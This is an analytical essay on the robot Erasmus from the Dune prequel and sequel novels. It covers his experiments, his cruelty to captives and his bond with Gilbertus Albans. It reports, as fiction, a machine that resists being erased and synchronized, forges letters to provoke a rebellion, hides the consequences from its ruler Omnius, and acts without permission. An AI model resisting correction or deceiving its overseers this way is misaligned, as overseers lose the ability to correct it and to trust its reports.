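# Erasmus, the robot who studies humans in Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson's Dune novels

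## Who Erasmus is and how he differs from Omnius

Erasmus is a robot in Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson's science fiction novels set in the universe of Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965). He wants to understand humans, so he imitates them, questions them and experiments on captives. He does this while serving Omnius, a computer ruler with whom he often disagrees.

Brian Herbert, Frank Herbert's son, was already a novelist when he and Anderson began extending the series. In Frank Herbert's own books, the ancient war in which humans freed themselves from "thinking machines" (computers and robots with minds of their own) is only background. This war, the Butlerian Jihad, takes place more than 10,000 years before the events of *Dune*. Brian Herbert and Anderson made it the subject of a trilogy. They worked from Frank Herbert's notes, according to the official Dune Novels site's page for the first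 volume, *The Butlerian Jihad*.

Erasmus appears in three groups of novels. The *Legends of Dune* trilogy, about the war, consists of *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), *The Machine Crusade* (2003) and *The Battle of Corrin* (2004). *Hunters of Dune* (2006) and *Sandworms of Dune* (2007) are set some 15,000 years later and conclude Frank Herbert's original story. The *Great Schools of Dune* trilogy, consisting of *Sisterhood of Dune* (2012), *Mentats of Dune* (2014) and *Navigators of Dune* (2016), is set just after the war and covers the middle of Erasmus's story, though its first book came out five years after the novel that ends it.

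### The machine empire and synchronization

Omnius exists because of human carelessness. In the prologue to *The Butlerian Jihad*, which the bookseller Powell's reprints, the people of an old interstellar empire have let machines take over their daily tasks and have lost their ambition. Twenty rebels, who call themselves Titans, seize the empire after their programmer, Barbarossa, turns its servile machines into soldiers by giving them certain human characteristics, including the desire to conquer. The Titans later become "cymeks" by having their brains moved into canisters that plug into mechanical bodies, and they rule for a century. Then one of them, Xerxes, hands too much control to his computer network so that he has more time for his pleasures. The network takes his planet, spreads to the others before the Titans can warn one another, and names itself Omnius. By the time of the Jihad,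 it has held its planets, the Synchronized Worlds, for a thousand years. The Titans serve it unwillingly, and an alliance of free humans, the League of Nobles, survives at the edges.

The Synchronized Worlds get their name from a technical problem. *Historie Duny* (Herbert and Anderson, 2024), the Czech edition of *The Butlerian Jihad*, explains that the limits of circuitry and transmission speed keep any single computer mind from extending beyond one planet. Omnius therefore runs as a separate copy on each world. Each copy sees different things and would in time become a different mind. To prevent this, fifteen ships travel fixed routes and update the copy at each stop with the current version of Omnius. The copies remain nearly identical rulers who share one another's experience, but only as fast as the ships can bring it. If a ship fails to arrive, the copy at its destination does not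 know what has happened elsewhere, and this weakness matters a good deal to Erasmus.

Most robots in this empire are little more than extensions of the local Omnius. Synchronization is much more serious for a robot that has developed independently than for a planetary copy of Omnius. According to the Dune Wiki, an encyclopedia maintained by readers of the novels, it would erase all the robot's data, memories and experience. The robot would lose its personality too, because robots of the same design differ only in what has happened to them since they were built, and synchronization would replace each robot's own record of those events with a common one.

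The case of Seurat, the robot captain of one of the update ships, suggests that contact with Omnius need not destroy a robot's self. Seurat regularly receives new instructions and memories from the evermind (the novels' other word for Omnius), yet he has a personality, including a weakness for terrible jokes. He has had room to develop it because he spends so long between the stars, out of contact. Presumably, then, a robot loses its self when its old memories are overwritten, not when it receives new ones.

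### How Erasmus became independent

Erasmus became independent by accident. According to the Dune Wiki, he was lost in a crevasse and spent years there with nothing to do but think. Much as Seurat does on long voyages, he accumulated thoughts that no other machine shared and that no update replaced. By the time he was recovered, he had an individuality that he considered too valuable to lose, and he asked Omnius not to erase and synchronize him.

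Omnius tolerated Erasmus's independence. In the first novel, this arrangement is already old. Erasmus has built up an identity over centuries, along with something resembling an ego, and Omnius regards him as a bit of a curiosity. He still obeys orders but has more freedom than other robots in how he carries them out, though Omnius could take that freedom away. According to the same wiki entry, he often worried about the day when Omnius would ask him to synchronize.

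Because of this, he cares about his own survival as well as knowledge. In Erasmus's first chapter, Omnius remarks that a machine can have duplicates and backups, while a dead human is gone for good. Erasmus is an exception, because unless somebody copies him first, erasure would be as final for him as death is for his slaves.

### Face, robes and villa

Erasmus first appears strolling across the courtyard of his villa on the planet Corrin, with a fluid walk learned from centuries of watching people move. His face is a blank, mirrored oval, which he can shape into expressions by moving a film of metallic polymer. Herbert and Anderson compare these expressions to the masks of ancient theatre. The comparison is apt because a mask shows an emotion whether or not the actor feels it.

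The rest of his life is similarly staged. He wears a heavy gold robe with crimson trim, which sets him apart from lesser robots. He designed the villa himself, with its fountains, tapestries and statues of semi-precious stone, after long study of what humans consider classical beauty, and he is proud of his taste. He owns five such villas, one of them on Earth. He thinks his research has also made him vain, and he rather enjoys it.

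Erasmus also dines, though he doesn't need food. Slaves bring him dishes, and he dips a sensor probe into each one to record its flavours. He wants to know why rich people eat with so much ceremony, and why they rank one dish above another when the two are equally nourishing. He concludes that humans make up for their brutally short lives with senses capable of great intensity. The theory has some merit, but he is generalising about people when he has only sampled food through a probe, and he half knows this. He has built a module to simulate the human senses, but he wants to feel more than it allows. The cymeks may have an advantage here because they have human brains, but he can never find out for certain.

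The dinner ends badly when a nervous chef drops a carving knife, which scratches Erasmus's leg. Erasmus picks it up, chats with Omnius about how easily individual humans die, and then without warning drives it into the man's heart. He considers copying the victim's look of disbelief and betrayal on his own face but decides he will never need it. Then he tastes the blood. The blurb for the novel in Tattered Cover's *Dune* listing calls him "maliciously curious". The scene supports both words, though his malice is unusual because he bears the chef no grudge and simply finds violence interesting and often pleasant.

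His notebooks contain something like a justification. Many chapters open with extracts from invented documents, a habit of Frank Herbert's, and several of these documents are by Erasmus. Goodreads' *The Butlerian Jihad Quotes* includes an extract from his "Corrin Notes" in which he blames Aristotle for teaching people to separate mind from body. The delusions that followed, he writes, include the beliefs that "power can be understood without applying it" and that "life can be understood without death." If those are delusions, a researcher who wants to understand power and life can't just watch from a distance, but has to give orders and kill.

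Erasmus's imitation of humans still has limits. By the opening of *The Battle of Corrin*, excerpted in BingeBooks' *Dune* (2007), he wears a plush crimson robe to look more lordly. He swirls it as he passes cells full of dying captives, who take no notice. He explains this by saying that humans have difficulty concentrating on matters that do not directly affect them. He has learned that fine clothes are supposed to impress people, but he doesn't see that these captives might be preoccupied with dying.

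### Order against curiosity

Omnius tolerates Erasmus's studies because it wants a detailed model that will reliably predict human behaviour, so that it can make humans useful. Erasmus has the broader and vaguer aim of finding the essence of humanity, what makes humans, who built the first machines, different from their creations. He has absorbed human art, music, philosophy and literature in the hope of finding it, and even wonders whether to call it a soul.

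The two aims are compatible for a while because both require live humans. When the story starts, the Titan general Agamemnon has spent years urging Omnius to get rid of the humans on the Synchronized Worlds, but Omnius has refused. Barbarossa, the programmer, explains to his fellow Titans that Omnius regards people as a resource and dislikes waste. But Omnius will keep them only while they are useful. Over the dinner described above, it tells Erasmus that it has launched a new offensive against the League, which will either bring the free worlds under control or destroy the humans left there, and that it does not mind which. It adds that very few humans are worth keeping, and possibly none. Erasmus strongly dislikes this idea.

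Erasmus does not object out of mercy. In *The Battle of Corrin*, set decades later, Omnius is ready to release an engineered plague and would be content with total extinction. Erasmus, who helped develop the plague, has reservations because he needs people for his laboratory and field studies and is attached to his human ward, Gilbertus Albans. The narration gives his conclusion: "They couldn't all be killed. Just most of them." He also admires humans' ability to adapt to adversity by unorthodox means and wishes machines could learn it. When he starts to tell Omnius what humans do better than machines, Omnius impatiently begs him not to begin another of his lists.

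Erasmus and Omnius nevertheless depend on each other. Omnius provides Erasmus with villas, laboratories and captives, and allows him to continue existing as a separate mind. In return, Erasmus provides expertise that Omnius lacks and cannot easily develop because it has too little interest in the details. According to the Dune Wiki, Omnius asks Erasmus about human religions when religion begins to drive the human war effort. Omnius also studies Erasmus, sending small flying cameras after him wherever he walks. Erasmus is happy to describe this as a division of labour in which Omnius studies him and he studies humans.

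Erasmus's security depends partly on which copy of Omnius he is dealing with, because the copies differ slightly despite their updates. The one on Earth tolerates his experiments and theories, while the one on Corrin is impatient with him and often erratic, even paranoid. The Corrin copy eventually takes a copy of Erasmus into its own mind, a fate he had feared in some form since the crevasse. According to the same wiki entry, this Omnius's behaviour then became worse.

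### The first wager

Erasmus and Omnius test their disagreement about humans through a bet on Earth. The bet concerns trustees, the humans who serve the machines in return for privileges. The machines usually assume that comfort guarantees a trustee's loyalty. When the trustee Vorian Atreides jokes about sabotaging the ship he co-pilots with the robot Seurat, Seurat replies that a common slave might do that, but Vorian has too much to lose. Erasmus disagrees with this view. He invites Omnius to name some loyal trustees and offers to turn them against their masters. In the Dune Wiki's version, Omnius accepts but warns that it will exterminate humans if they prove too unpredictable. This dismays Erasmus, who would run out of test subjects.

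According to Dune Wiki's *Iblis Ginjo* entry, Erasmus sends anonymous letters to several crew bosses, hinting at a secret underground movement that does not exist. Ginjo, one of the recipients, is a good test of the theory because he commands a legion of slaves building a monument to the Titans, is proud of his position, and hopes to become a cymek himself. He thinks of reporting the letters but decides to wait. Over time he comes to see the machines as evil and realizes that he could organize a rebellion of his own. Eklo, an ancient philosopher, advises him that religion would be the best weapon. Ginjo spreads discontent among his workers so discreetly that neither Omnius nor the cymeks notice. When Erasmus kills the infant son of his captive Serena Butler in view of the slaves, they attack a robot, and Ginjo orders a general revolt, which begins the Jihad. He then escapes from Earth on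 Seurat's ship with Serena and Vorian.

Erasmus has won the bet as stated, since a privileged servant of the machines has rebelled, as he said one could. But the prediction was easy in at least two respects. He wrote to several people and needed only one of them to rebel, so the result is little evidence that he could have picked out Ginjo beforehand. He also prompted the rebellion himself. In an extract from his laboratory records at the head of his first chapter, Erasmus asks whether the subject or the observer has the greater influence. In this experiment Ginjo, the subject, made real a conspiracy that Erasmus, the observer, had invented.

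Erasmus predicted none of what made the revolt important. The bet did not require a religious war, and he had every reason to avoid one because he dreaded losing his test subjects. He was looking for disloyalty in a handful of individuals, but his own act set off a movement. In another of the extracts on Goodreads, he writes, "Theories, like living things, do not always scale up," which applies well to the wager. If understanding people means being able to explain and predict what they feel and do, Erasmus understood, as Omnius and Seurat did not, that privilege does not determine a person's loyalty, but he did not understand what would make thousands of people act together.

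In making the bet, Erasmus also seems not to have considered that the better he proved his point, the more reason Omnius would have to carry out its threat. Omnius responded to the revolt by killing Earth's slave population, and it sent a ship to carry the extinction order to the other Synchronized Worlds. The League's forces then destroyed the Earth copy of Omnius, and Vorian captured the ship's copy before it could deliver the order. The Dune Wiki calls the wager "abortive", presumably because the Earth Omnius was destroyed before the bet could be settled.

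Corrin's Omnius became the chief copy, but it didn't know the details of what had happened. Erasmus was the only remaining machine that did, and he kept quiet. An extract from his "Reflections on Sentient Biologicals" near the end of the novel (p. 610) credits machines with "reliability and a complete lack of guile", and adds that these can also be disadvantages. Reflections of Dune (2010), a reader's blog, took this as a sign that Erasmus is learning. By that point he had forged letters from an imaginary resistance and was hiding the consequences from Omnius.

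## The experiments on captives and the killing of Serena Butler's son

Serena Butler had lived in Erasmus's villa on Earth for almost two years when he killed her son. Her father was viceroy of the League of Nobles, and at nineteen she was already speaking in its parliament against slavery, which some League planets still practised. After the machines invaded the planet Giedi Prime and the League did nothing, she secretly organised a small force to retake it, according to BreezeWiki's *Serena Butler*, a copy of the Dune Wiki article. The plan worked, but the Titan Barbarossa captured her. When she reached Erasmus's household, a medical examination showed she was pregnant by Xavier Harkonnen, a League officer. He and her family thought she was dead.

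Erasmus kept most of his captives in slave pens, where he tortured some and cut others open alive. Serena fared much better, tending his gardens and arguing with him. A line from the novel, quoted on Goodreads, compares the two as gardeners because Erasmus "frequently needed to prune and weed the human race".

### Why he valued her, and then her child got in the way

Serena disagreed with Erasmus, though fear gave his slaves every reason to agree with him. He told her that they had a great deal in common because each had "an independent mind", and that he respected this in her because it was so much a part of his own personality, so he was largely praising himself. He had reason to value independence, since he kept his own only because Omnius let him. But he does not seem to have considered that someone with an independent mind might want to run her own life.

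Serena's pregnancy gave Erasmus a chance to study the attachment between a mother and her baby, which might help him find what separates humans from the machines they built. Fandom's *Manion Butler the Innocent* describes him as curious and excited about the birth. Serena named the boy Manion, after her father.

Serena then became busy with motherhood and talked less to Erasmus, who admired her conversation. He treated this as interference with the experiment, although her preference for her baby's company was arguably the kind of result he was after, and he could watch it every day in his own house.

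The two wiki articles give slightly different motives for what he did next. In Fandom's version, he killed Manion to get back Serena's full attention. In BreezeWiki's, he thought about the matter for a long time and became convinced that she would be better off without children. The second motive sounds like concern for her, but the life he considered best for her also left her the most time for him, and neither article suggests that he asked her what she wanted. His concern is also harder to believe because he never gave up anything he wanted for the sake of her welfare.

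Erasmus removed Serena's uterus so that she could have no more children. Then he threw her son Manion, who was about a year old, from a balcony in front of her.

### What he failed to foresee

Serena attacked one of the guard robots with her own hands and destroyed it. The slaves had presumably seen Erasmus kill people before, but they had not seen one of his captives fight back and win. They were astonished and called out her name.

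Erasmus should have heeded his own theory about humans. Just before he stabs the chef at dinner, he explains to Omnius that humans are much harder to deal with as a species than individually, because under threat they draw together and become more powerful and dangerous. He adds that it is sometimes best to surprise them. He puts the knife down and strikes only after the chef sighs with relief, so he can evidently tell when a man has stopped being frightened and take advantage of it. The other slaves huddle by the door while he studies their fear, and none of them attacks him.

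Erasmus could have seen that killing Manion was a bad plan, because Serena would not go back to having interesting conversations with the robot who had killed her baby. He could hardly have predicted that the killing would lead to a century of war. Manion's death would probably not have caused a revolt if the slaves had not already been restless and Iblis Ginjo had not been ready to lead them, though Erasmus had helped make Ginjo ready through the letters he sent for his wager with Omnius.

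Erasmus had also criticized Omnius at dinner, saying that claims of superiority often depend on filtering out details that do not fit a preconceived idea. Erasmus did the same with Serena's love for her son, which he had noticed mainly because it left her less time to talk to Erasmus.

Serena and her companions took Manion's body with them when they escaped, and the League made him a martyr. According to Fandom, people put up shrines to him, traded in his supposed relics and named the marigold "Manion's Flower", and soldiers shouted his name and his mother's as battle cries. The body on display in his main shrine was a replica. This was Ginjo's idea, and Serena knew about it.

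In an extract from the Czech edition of *The Machine Crusade* at the bookseller Palmknihy, a writer looking back after more than two decades of war says Serena used her son's death to rouse the League. This led to the atomic attack that destroyed the Earth copy of Omnius and killed every human still alive on the planet. The writer calls this a terrible loss for something that was not even a victory.

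### He learns about martyrs

Erasmus eventually learned something from this. Thirty-seven years after Manion's death, Serena travelled to Corrin, supposedly to negotiate a truce. Support for the war had weakened, and she and Ginjo had agreed that she would provoke the machines into killing her. Omnius was about to have her killed, but Erasmus, who had been reading historical archives, noticed that she was smiling and ordered the executioners to stop. According to BreezeWiki, he told Omnius that she was bait and wanted to become a martyr.

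Erasmus had worked out from Serena's expression what she wanted, and had predicted how people on distant planets would react to her death. He had done neither with Manion. Although he understood her better, he showed no more concern for her than before, since he wanted her alive only because her death would help the League. He did not foresee that Niriem, a member of Serena's own party, had orders from Ginjo to kill her if the plan failed. Niriem killed her, and Ginjo then gave the League forged images of the machines torturing her to death.

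Later the geneticist Rekur Van brought Erasmus the cells to make a clone of Serena. The clone had none of her memories or passion and could not continue the conversations Erasmus had valued. He thought her a shallow replica and killed her out of disappointment. Perhaps he should have expected the clone to differ from Serena, because his own personality also came from his experiences.

### The laboratory on Corrin

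When *The Battle of Corrin* opens, the war has lasted almost a century, and Erasmus is testing a plague that Omnius hopes will end it. Omnius favors disease because it would kill people and leave their cities and equipment for the machines. In the excerpt on BingeBooks, Erasmus has strapped infected captives to beds in sealed rooms, and he finds the pecking order among the dying "fascinating, even amusing". The virus directly kills 43% of those who catch it, more than any other in recorded history, but he considers it "not at all perfect".

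Erasmus wants to spare some humans mainly because he needs them for his studies, not out of concern for their welfare. Apart from Gilbertus, he calls these people "sufficient organic material". He also admires how resilient humans are, and he is more comfortable about infecting them because he tells himself that no epidemic could wipe them out.

His partner in the work is Rekur Van, one of the Tlulaxa, a people who sold transplant organs secretly taken from slaves until the League discovered the truth and mobs drove them into hiding. Van fled to the machines. Erasmus cut off his arms and legs to make him more manageable, attached him to a life-support socket and now calls him "Stump". Erasmus grafted the limbs onto two laboratory assistants, one of whom feeds Van with Van's former hands.

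Erasmus manages Van skilfully. He watches for changes of mood, drugs him before a tantrum can start, and rewards him with a favourite food. He is also trying to regrow Van's missing limbs, which gives Van something to hope for. When Van snaps at him during an examination, Erasmus replies, "Don't be rude. This is supposed to be a collaborative effort." On some days he provokes Van deliberately to see what he will do. Van knows he is being manipulated and complains that he has been left "with too few bargaining chips". He works on the plague anyway because, as Erasmus knows, he hates the League even more than he hates the machines.

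### What frightened captives could teach him

Erasmus can learn about humans from his methods, because fear and pain are part of human life and a researcher who never saw them would not fully understand it. He has learned enough from his captives to control Van for years.

But Erasmus mostly learns how people behave when he has locked them up. The pecking order that amuses him is among people dying in cells, and he may learn little from it about how they treated one another at home. Van's case is even harder to interpret, because his moods largely depend on how Erasmus drugged, rewarded or provoked him that day. Captives also have good reason to hide what they think. Erasmus could not have discovered Ginjo's plot on Earth by studying frightened faces, because the plotters were careful to look obedient.

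Serena taught Erasmus more than the people in the pens did because she was willing to contradict him. She was also a captive, so captivity alone did not prevent him from learning. He needed someone who would speak freely and keep caring about things that had nothing to do with him. He had that for about a year, until he killed her son, Manion. If he had been content to watch Serena with Manion, he might have learned something about love that the pens could never have shown him, though he would have had to accept less of her attention.

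### Does he have human values?

Erasmus has quite a lot of human values in the novels. He is vain about his robe and his taste. He enjoys irony, and finds it "wonderfully ironic" that Rekur Van, who cut up slaves for their organs, ended up without limbs. He likes Van's company because he finally has someone who speaks his scientific language. He would like to teach the four-armed assistant to juggle, since it might amuse Gilbertus.

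Erasmus's amusement at the dying captives and his pleasure in Van's company seem to be real enjoyments. The amusement comes to him in private, when he has nobody to impress, and the pleasure affects what he does. It is hard to know what more a real enjoyment would need. Some of his other enjoyments may be only imitations, like the expressions on his metal face. The narration describes his robe, for example, as an affectation.

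Erasmus enjoys Van's company, but Van's misery gives him no reason to stop. This is why his friendliness is so unpleasant. He likes Van enough to keep him, whereas a machine with no interest in people might have killed Van quickly or ignored him.

### The imagination of a vengeful human

The narration in the same chapter makes the odd claim that no robot or computer could have conceived death on the plague's scale, and that this required "the imagination of a vengeful human". Van fits the description, as he studies the day's casualty figures with relish and calls them delicious. Yorek Thurr, who first suggested using disease, was also a human traitor.

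Erasmus shows imagination without compassion in his laboratory, which complicates the official Dune Novels site's simpler description of the war, in which humans have only "imagination, compassion, and the capacity for love" against the machines' brute efficiency. The machines' aggression also has a human origin, because Barbarossa programmed the desire to conquer into them. The League doesn't behave much better when it gets the chance. Some of its planets keep slaves, and it responds to the plague with an atomic attack on the Synchronized Worlds that kills the human captives there along with the machines.

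Still, readers don't have to accept the remark. The scene follows Erasmus's thoughts, and the idea that only a human could be so cruel is convenient for a robot about to help kill most of humanity. Van designed the virus, but Omnius demanded a weapon, and Erasmus provided the laboratory and the people to test it on. He also notes that Vorian Atreides once tried something similar, by planting a computer virus in the updates that Seurat carried to the copies of Omnius. At most, one can conclude that the plague needed Van's malice, and that the machines supplied nearly everything else.

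### Why understanding did not lead to concern

Erasmus did not understand Serena very well, so Manion's death is not by itself good evidence that someone can understand people without caring about them. A more hopeful reader could argue that Erasmus's cruelty came from ignorance, and that he would have spared Manion if he had understood what the child meant to Serena.

Van's case makes this hard to believe. Erasmus knows what Van wants, what he fears and what will make him angry, and his predictions are usually right. He uses this knowledge to get more work out of Van. Knowing what hurts a person is equally useful for helping him or controlling him.

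Van has what remains of a human body, and Erasmus has put him through much of what Van's own people did to their slaves. He knows what it feels like to lose an arm and to be afraid of a laboratory, yet he is delighted when he looks at the mortality figures. His reaction counts against the hopeful reader's remaining reply, which is that Erasmus knows only how Van behaves, and that real understanding may require knowing what such things feel like, which Erasmus has never experienced.

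## Gilbertus Albans, the boy Erasmus raised

Erasmus came to care about one human, a boy he acquired to win a bet. In *The Machine Crusade*, the Omnius on Corrin bets that Erasmus will never turn a wild child from the slave pens into an orderly, logical person, however hard he tries. According to the Dune Wiki, Erasmus accepts with pleasure and picks the wildest-looking boy, who is blond. In a passage on Goodreads' *The Machine Crusade Quotes* that is probably about this boy, the narrator describes him as "barely distinguishable from an animal" and apparently determined to increase the universe's entropy all by himself.

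This was a fairer test than the first wager because Erasmus committed to a single subject in advance and chose the hardest case he could find. But Omnius had said "never", so one success would prove it wrong.

### How Erasmus taught him

Erasmus named the boy Gilbertus Albans because it sounded respectable, and he hoped the boy would behave accordingly. He spent the first few years drugging the boy and ridding him of his feral habits. He first tried kindness and rewards, which failed, and then strict supervision and punishment, which worked. After that he taught Gilbertus to organize his thoughts as a computer does, until he could remember everything, calculate at great speed and follow several lines of thought at once. By then Erasmus had won the bet, but he continued the training and added physical exercises until the young man's body was close to perfect as well.

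One boy's upbringing can't establish that punishment teaches better than kindness. Erasmus tried kindness first, when Gilbertus was fresh from the pens and had no reason to trust a robot, and turned to punishment later, when the boy was older and perhaps readier to learn from anybody. The wiki's account also suggests another explanation, that Gilbertus learned to think like a machine by imitating Erasmus, whom he had come to regard as his father. If so, the lessons depended on an attachment that Erasmus had not planned.

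The result also complicated Erasmus's search for what makes humans different from machines. He had shown that a human could think very much like a machine, and learned from this that the difference probably didn't lie in logic or memory. But his years of training had removed whatever else he might have studied in the boy.

Erasmus invented the word "Mentat" for what Gilbertus had become. In a passage on Goodreads' *The Battle of Corrin Quotes*, he explains that he is the mentor, Gilbertus is the mentee, and the subject is "mentation". He will call Gilbertus "my Mentat" whenever his performance especially pleases him, and he hopes Gilbertus will consider it "a term of endearment". Gilbertus grins and calls him Father. The name is kinder than "Stump", Erasmus's nickname for Rekur Van. Erasmus presents his affection as a reward for good work, but he does want Gilbertus to feel it as affection.

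In Frank Herbert's novels, humans have outlawed thinking machines, and noble houses employ Mentats, people trained to calculate in the machines' place. He named Gilbertus Albans as the founder of their order in *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), and Brian Herbert and Anderson later added the robot to Gilbertus's story. A reviewer at At Boundary's Edge (2021) enjoyed the irony that the Mentats, who are supposed to prove thinking machines unnecessary, learn methods that came from one.

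### The lesson with the mannequins

Erasmus also uses two mannequins to teach Gilbertus about courtship. He explains that the man kisses the woman's ear and promises his everlasting love, which is apparently a necessary procedure. According to Erasmus, they then kiss on the mouth and salivate heavily, which makes the woman more fertile. He rubs the mannequins' faces together briskly, tells the boy to remember "salivation and ovulation", and declares that Gilbertus now knows all he needs to.

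Erasmus has the events in roughly the right order but has invented causes to connect them. Because people kiss before they have children, he supposes that kissing helps to produce the children. This is an odd mistake for someone who has dissected so many humans, and a biology textbook would have corrected it. A textbook would have helped less with the promise of everlasting love, which Erasmus treats as one more step in the procedure. It doesn't seem to occur to him that the man might mean it.

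Erasmus is also rather put out that Gilbertus listens without any uneasiness. He evidently knows that young people are supposed to squirm during this talk, but they learn to squirm from other people, and a robot is raising Gilbertus. Erasmus himself starts to speak faster towards the end, like a parent who wants the conversation to be over. When Gilbertus half smiles, Erasmus takes it as a sign that the boy has understood, though the smile could mean other things.

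### The human shield at Corrin

After the plague, the League's atomic attack destroyed Omnius everywhere except on Corrin. The humans then surrounded the planet with satellites that would wreck the mind of any machine trying to leave. The stalemate lasted almost twenty years, until Vorian Atreides persuaded the League to attack.

Erasmus created a human shield by putting two million captives in an array of cargo containers rigged to explode if the human fleet advanced. It was called the Bridge of Hrethgir, after the machines' contemptuous word for humans. The plan relied on the League's officers caring about the captives. Vorian regarded the captives as a necessary loss, but his protégé Abulurd Harkonnen disagreed, and they argued until Vorian relieved him of command and confined him to his quarters. Abulurd then disabled the entire fleet's weapons in a last attempt to save the captives.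 The attack went ahead anyway, and many more people died than would have otherwise.

Gilbertus had slipped aboard one of the containers, which also held a clone of Serena Butler he was infatuated with. (Erasmus had already killed one clone of Serena, so this was presumably another.) If the trigger stayed armed and the fleet advanced, Gilbertus would die with everyone else, so Erasmus disabled the trigger. The humans fought their way through to Corrin, and mercenaries landed and destroyed Omnius, ending the machine empire.

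How much Erasmus gave up depends on whether the human shield would have stopped Vorian, who had already decided to accept the captives' deaths. The explosion might have killed two million people without stopping him. But the shield had already divided the League's commanders, and Erasmus gave it up when the machines most needed it.

In a reader's essay, *Answers... and Yet More Questions*, Dan Carlson (2005) took Vorian's side. He argued that Omnius could have used any delay to build another plague or something worse, and that preventing this was worth sacrificing two million lives. He thought Abulurd's hope of finding another way was noble but wishful. Unlike Vorian, Erasmus put his whole side at risk for one person, Gilbertus. Abulurd ruined his career trying to save the other captives, but it was Erasmus who saved them, and only because they happened to be in the same trap as Gilbertus.

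### Was it love?

Gilbertus began as an experiment, and Erasmus had been working on him for about seventy years by the time of the Battle of Corrin. Erasmus often treated him as a careful researcher might treat an irreplaceable subject. When Gilbertus was about twenty, for example, Erasmus gave him a life-extending treatment, which also allowed the study to continue longer.

But Erasmus did this without Omnius's permission, even though his independence depended on Omnius's tolerance. If research had been his only motive at Corrin, he would have left the trigger alone. He stood to lose his laboratory, all his other subjects and quite possibly himself, and he could hardly count on studying Gilbertus in a galaxy run by people who destroyed robots on sight. Erasmus also separates the two motives in his own mind. In the plague chapter at BingeBooks, he thinks of Gilbertus as a "surrogate son",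 while he needs, "in a purely scientific sense", to keep other humans alive.

Possessiveness is harder to rule out. Erasmus chose the boy's name, modelled the boy's mind on his own and had his body trained to a specification, and people will go to great lengths to save a thing they have made. Erasmus had also killed Manion for taking up Serena's attention. The clone was a similar rival for Gilbertus's attention, and Gilbertus had just entered a container full of explosives because of his infatuation with her. This time Erasmus saved the rival too, but he may have had no way to save one without the other, so this is only modest evidence that he had become less jealous.

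The best evidence that Erasmus loved Gilbertus is that the attachment surprised him, as the Dune Wiki reports. He had no theory that predicted it, and it served none of his plans. He had once wanted to observe the bond between parent and child, and he seems to have developed that bond with Gilbertus.

Erasmus was concerned for Gilbertus in the sense that he treated Gilbertus's welfare as a reason to act, and at Corrin it outweighed nearly everything else he wanted. Love seems a fair word for that, even if it came with some pride of ownership, as it does for many human parents. But he never extended this concern to anyone else in the pens. He had picked Gilbertus for being the wildest child there, so he had good reason to think the others could have turned out at least as well. He kept experimenting on them anyway, which was both cruel and poorly reasoned.

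### The core in the headmaster's office

When Erasmus realized that humans were going to rule, he suggested that Gilbertus teach them to think efficiently, and Gilbertus did. Gilbertus also smuggled away Erasmus's memory core, which holds the robot's mind and can survive without his body. Erasmus, who had kept thousands of captives, now depended on a former slave for his existence. When *Sisterhood of Dune* opens, eighty years later, Gilbertus is running a school for Mentats on the planet Lampadas and hiding the core there. According to the Kirkus review of *Mentats of Dune*, he keeps it in his office.

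The secret was dangerous because Manford Torondo led a mass movement, the Butlerians, whose mobs destroyed technology across the human planets. Torondo approved of Mentats because they showed that people didn't need computers, and he sometimes used their calculations himself, but he would not have approved of training that came from Erasmus. Gilbertus had already nearly lost the school by suggesting in a classroom debate that thinking machines might not have been as terrible as the Butlerians claimed.

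A chapter of *Mentats of Dune* on the publisher's Tor/Forge Blog shows how much Gilbertus still takes after Erasmus. He is nearly two centuries old but still looks young, so he dusts his hair with grey and roughens his skin before he meets visitors. He puts on a carmine-red robe much like Erasmus's crimson one. He has built his school beside a swamp full of predators because he believes danger and isolation concentrate the mind. He teaches that a Mentat should never be an advocate, only "a tool, an analytical device".

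During the visit, students cross the swamp on hidden stepping stones whose positions they have had to memorize. A reptile seizes one student and drags her under. Gilbertus "did not let himself show emotion", which suggests that he has some to hide and makes him almost the opposite of Erasmus with his mask-like expressions. But Gilbertus does not stop the exercise for good or question the site. He assures his visitors that their relative Anna Corrino is safe because she isn't allowed outside the walls.

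Anna is the emperor's sister. A poison she took at another school has damaged her mind, and she spends her days absorbed in details, such as how many flies die when students burn off the marsh grass. Gilbertus is patient with her and turns the question into a calculation she can enjoy. When one of the visitors tells him he has an "incalculably precious treasure" in Anna, he nods, but he is thinking of the memory core. He knows hiding it is the school's greatest risk. He is endangering all his students to protect Erasmus, much as Erasmus endangered the machines to protect Gilbertus.

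### Why he stayed loyal

Gilbertus must have known what Erasmus did to people. He had lived in the slave pens and then beside the laboratory on Corrin, and his training let him remember everything.

Gilbertus still had strong personal reasons to be loyal to Erasmus, who had taken him out of the pens, given him an education and a very long life, and sacrificed a great deal to save him at Corrin. Erasmus was also the only parent he knew, so Gilbertus learned what was normal from the robot whose conduct most needed judging. Erasmus remained useful too, because Gilbertus drew on his knowledge to run the school, though he feared that even his most supportive students would balk if they knew.

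This explains a child's loyalty better than that of a man who then spent eighty years among other humans. One of his writings suggests how he stayed loyal. In an extract from his "Conversations with Erasmus" on Goodreads' *Mentats of Dune Quotes*, Gilbertus observes that each side in a great conflict fights for beliefs it considers worth dying for, and regrets that no "objective, omnipotent arbiter" exists to settle the merits. This is reasonable about some wars, but cutting captives open alive was plainly wrong, and no arbiter is needed to settle that. The view is comfortable for someone with Erasmus in his office because it reduces the pens to one side's position in a dispute.

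Gilbertus got most of his mind and methods from Erasmus. In return, he gave Erasmus someone to trust, which the robot had not found among other humans or machines, and eventually ensured his survival. Erasmus also learned that he could become attached to a person, which he could not have discovered by watching captives through a window. Neither gave the other much practice in caring about strangers.

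Gilbertus did finally take a stand on behalf of other people. He had taught his students to be tools, but when Torondo wanted the Mentats to swear an oath to the Butlerians, Gilbertus refused to force them. In response, the Butlerians invaded the school and exposed his past as a machine sympathizer, and Torondo executed him. A reader on Goodreads admired him for "standing firm for free speech and logical thought".

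### Erasmus without Gilbertus

Anna Corrino escaped from Lampadas with the memory core. She had befriended Erasmus while he was hidden at the school, and in *Navigators of Dune* she confides in him. Draigo Roget, once Gilbertus's best student and now the leading Mentat, also helps him. Erasmus then gets a human body, which he had wanted since his days on Corrin, when he dipped a probe into his dinner. He can now experience the senses for himself as he continues his study of humankind.

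An enemy had killed Erasmus's son, as Erasmus had killed Serena's. If grief had changed how he treated people, the change should have shown in his behaviour towards Anna, who had rescued him and trusted him. According to *Navigators of Dune (Mini-Review)* (2023), a post on a reader's blog, he tells himself that she is just a new experiment. The reviewer thinks he is obviously in love with her and has always had more human emotions than he realizes. The reviewer compares his jealousy over Serena to an older child's jealousy when a new baby arrives.

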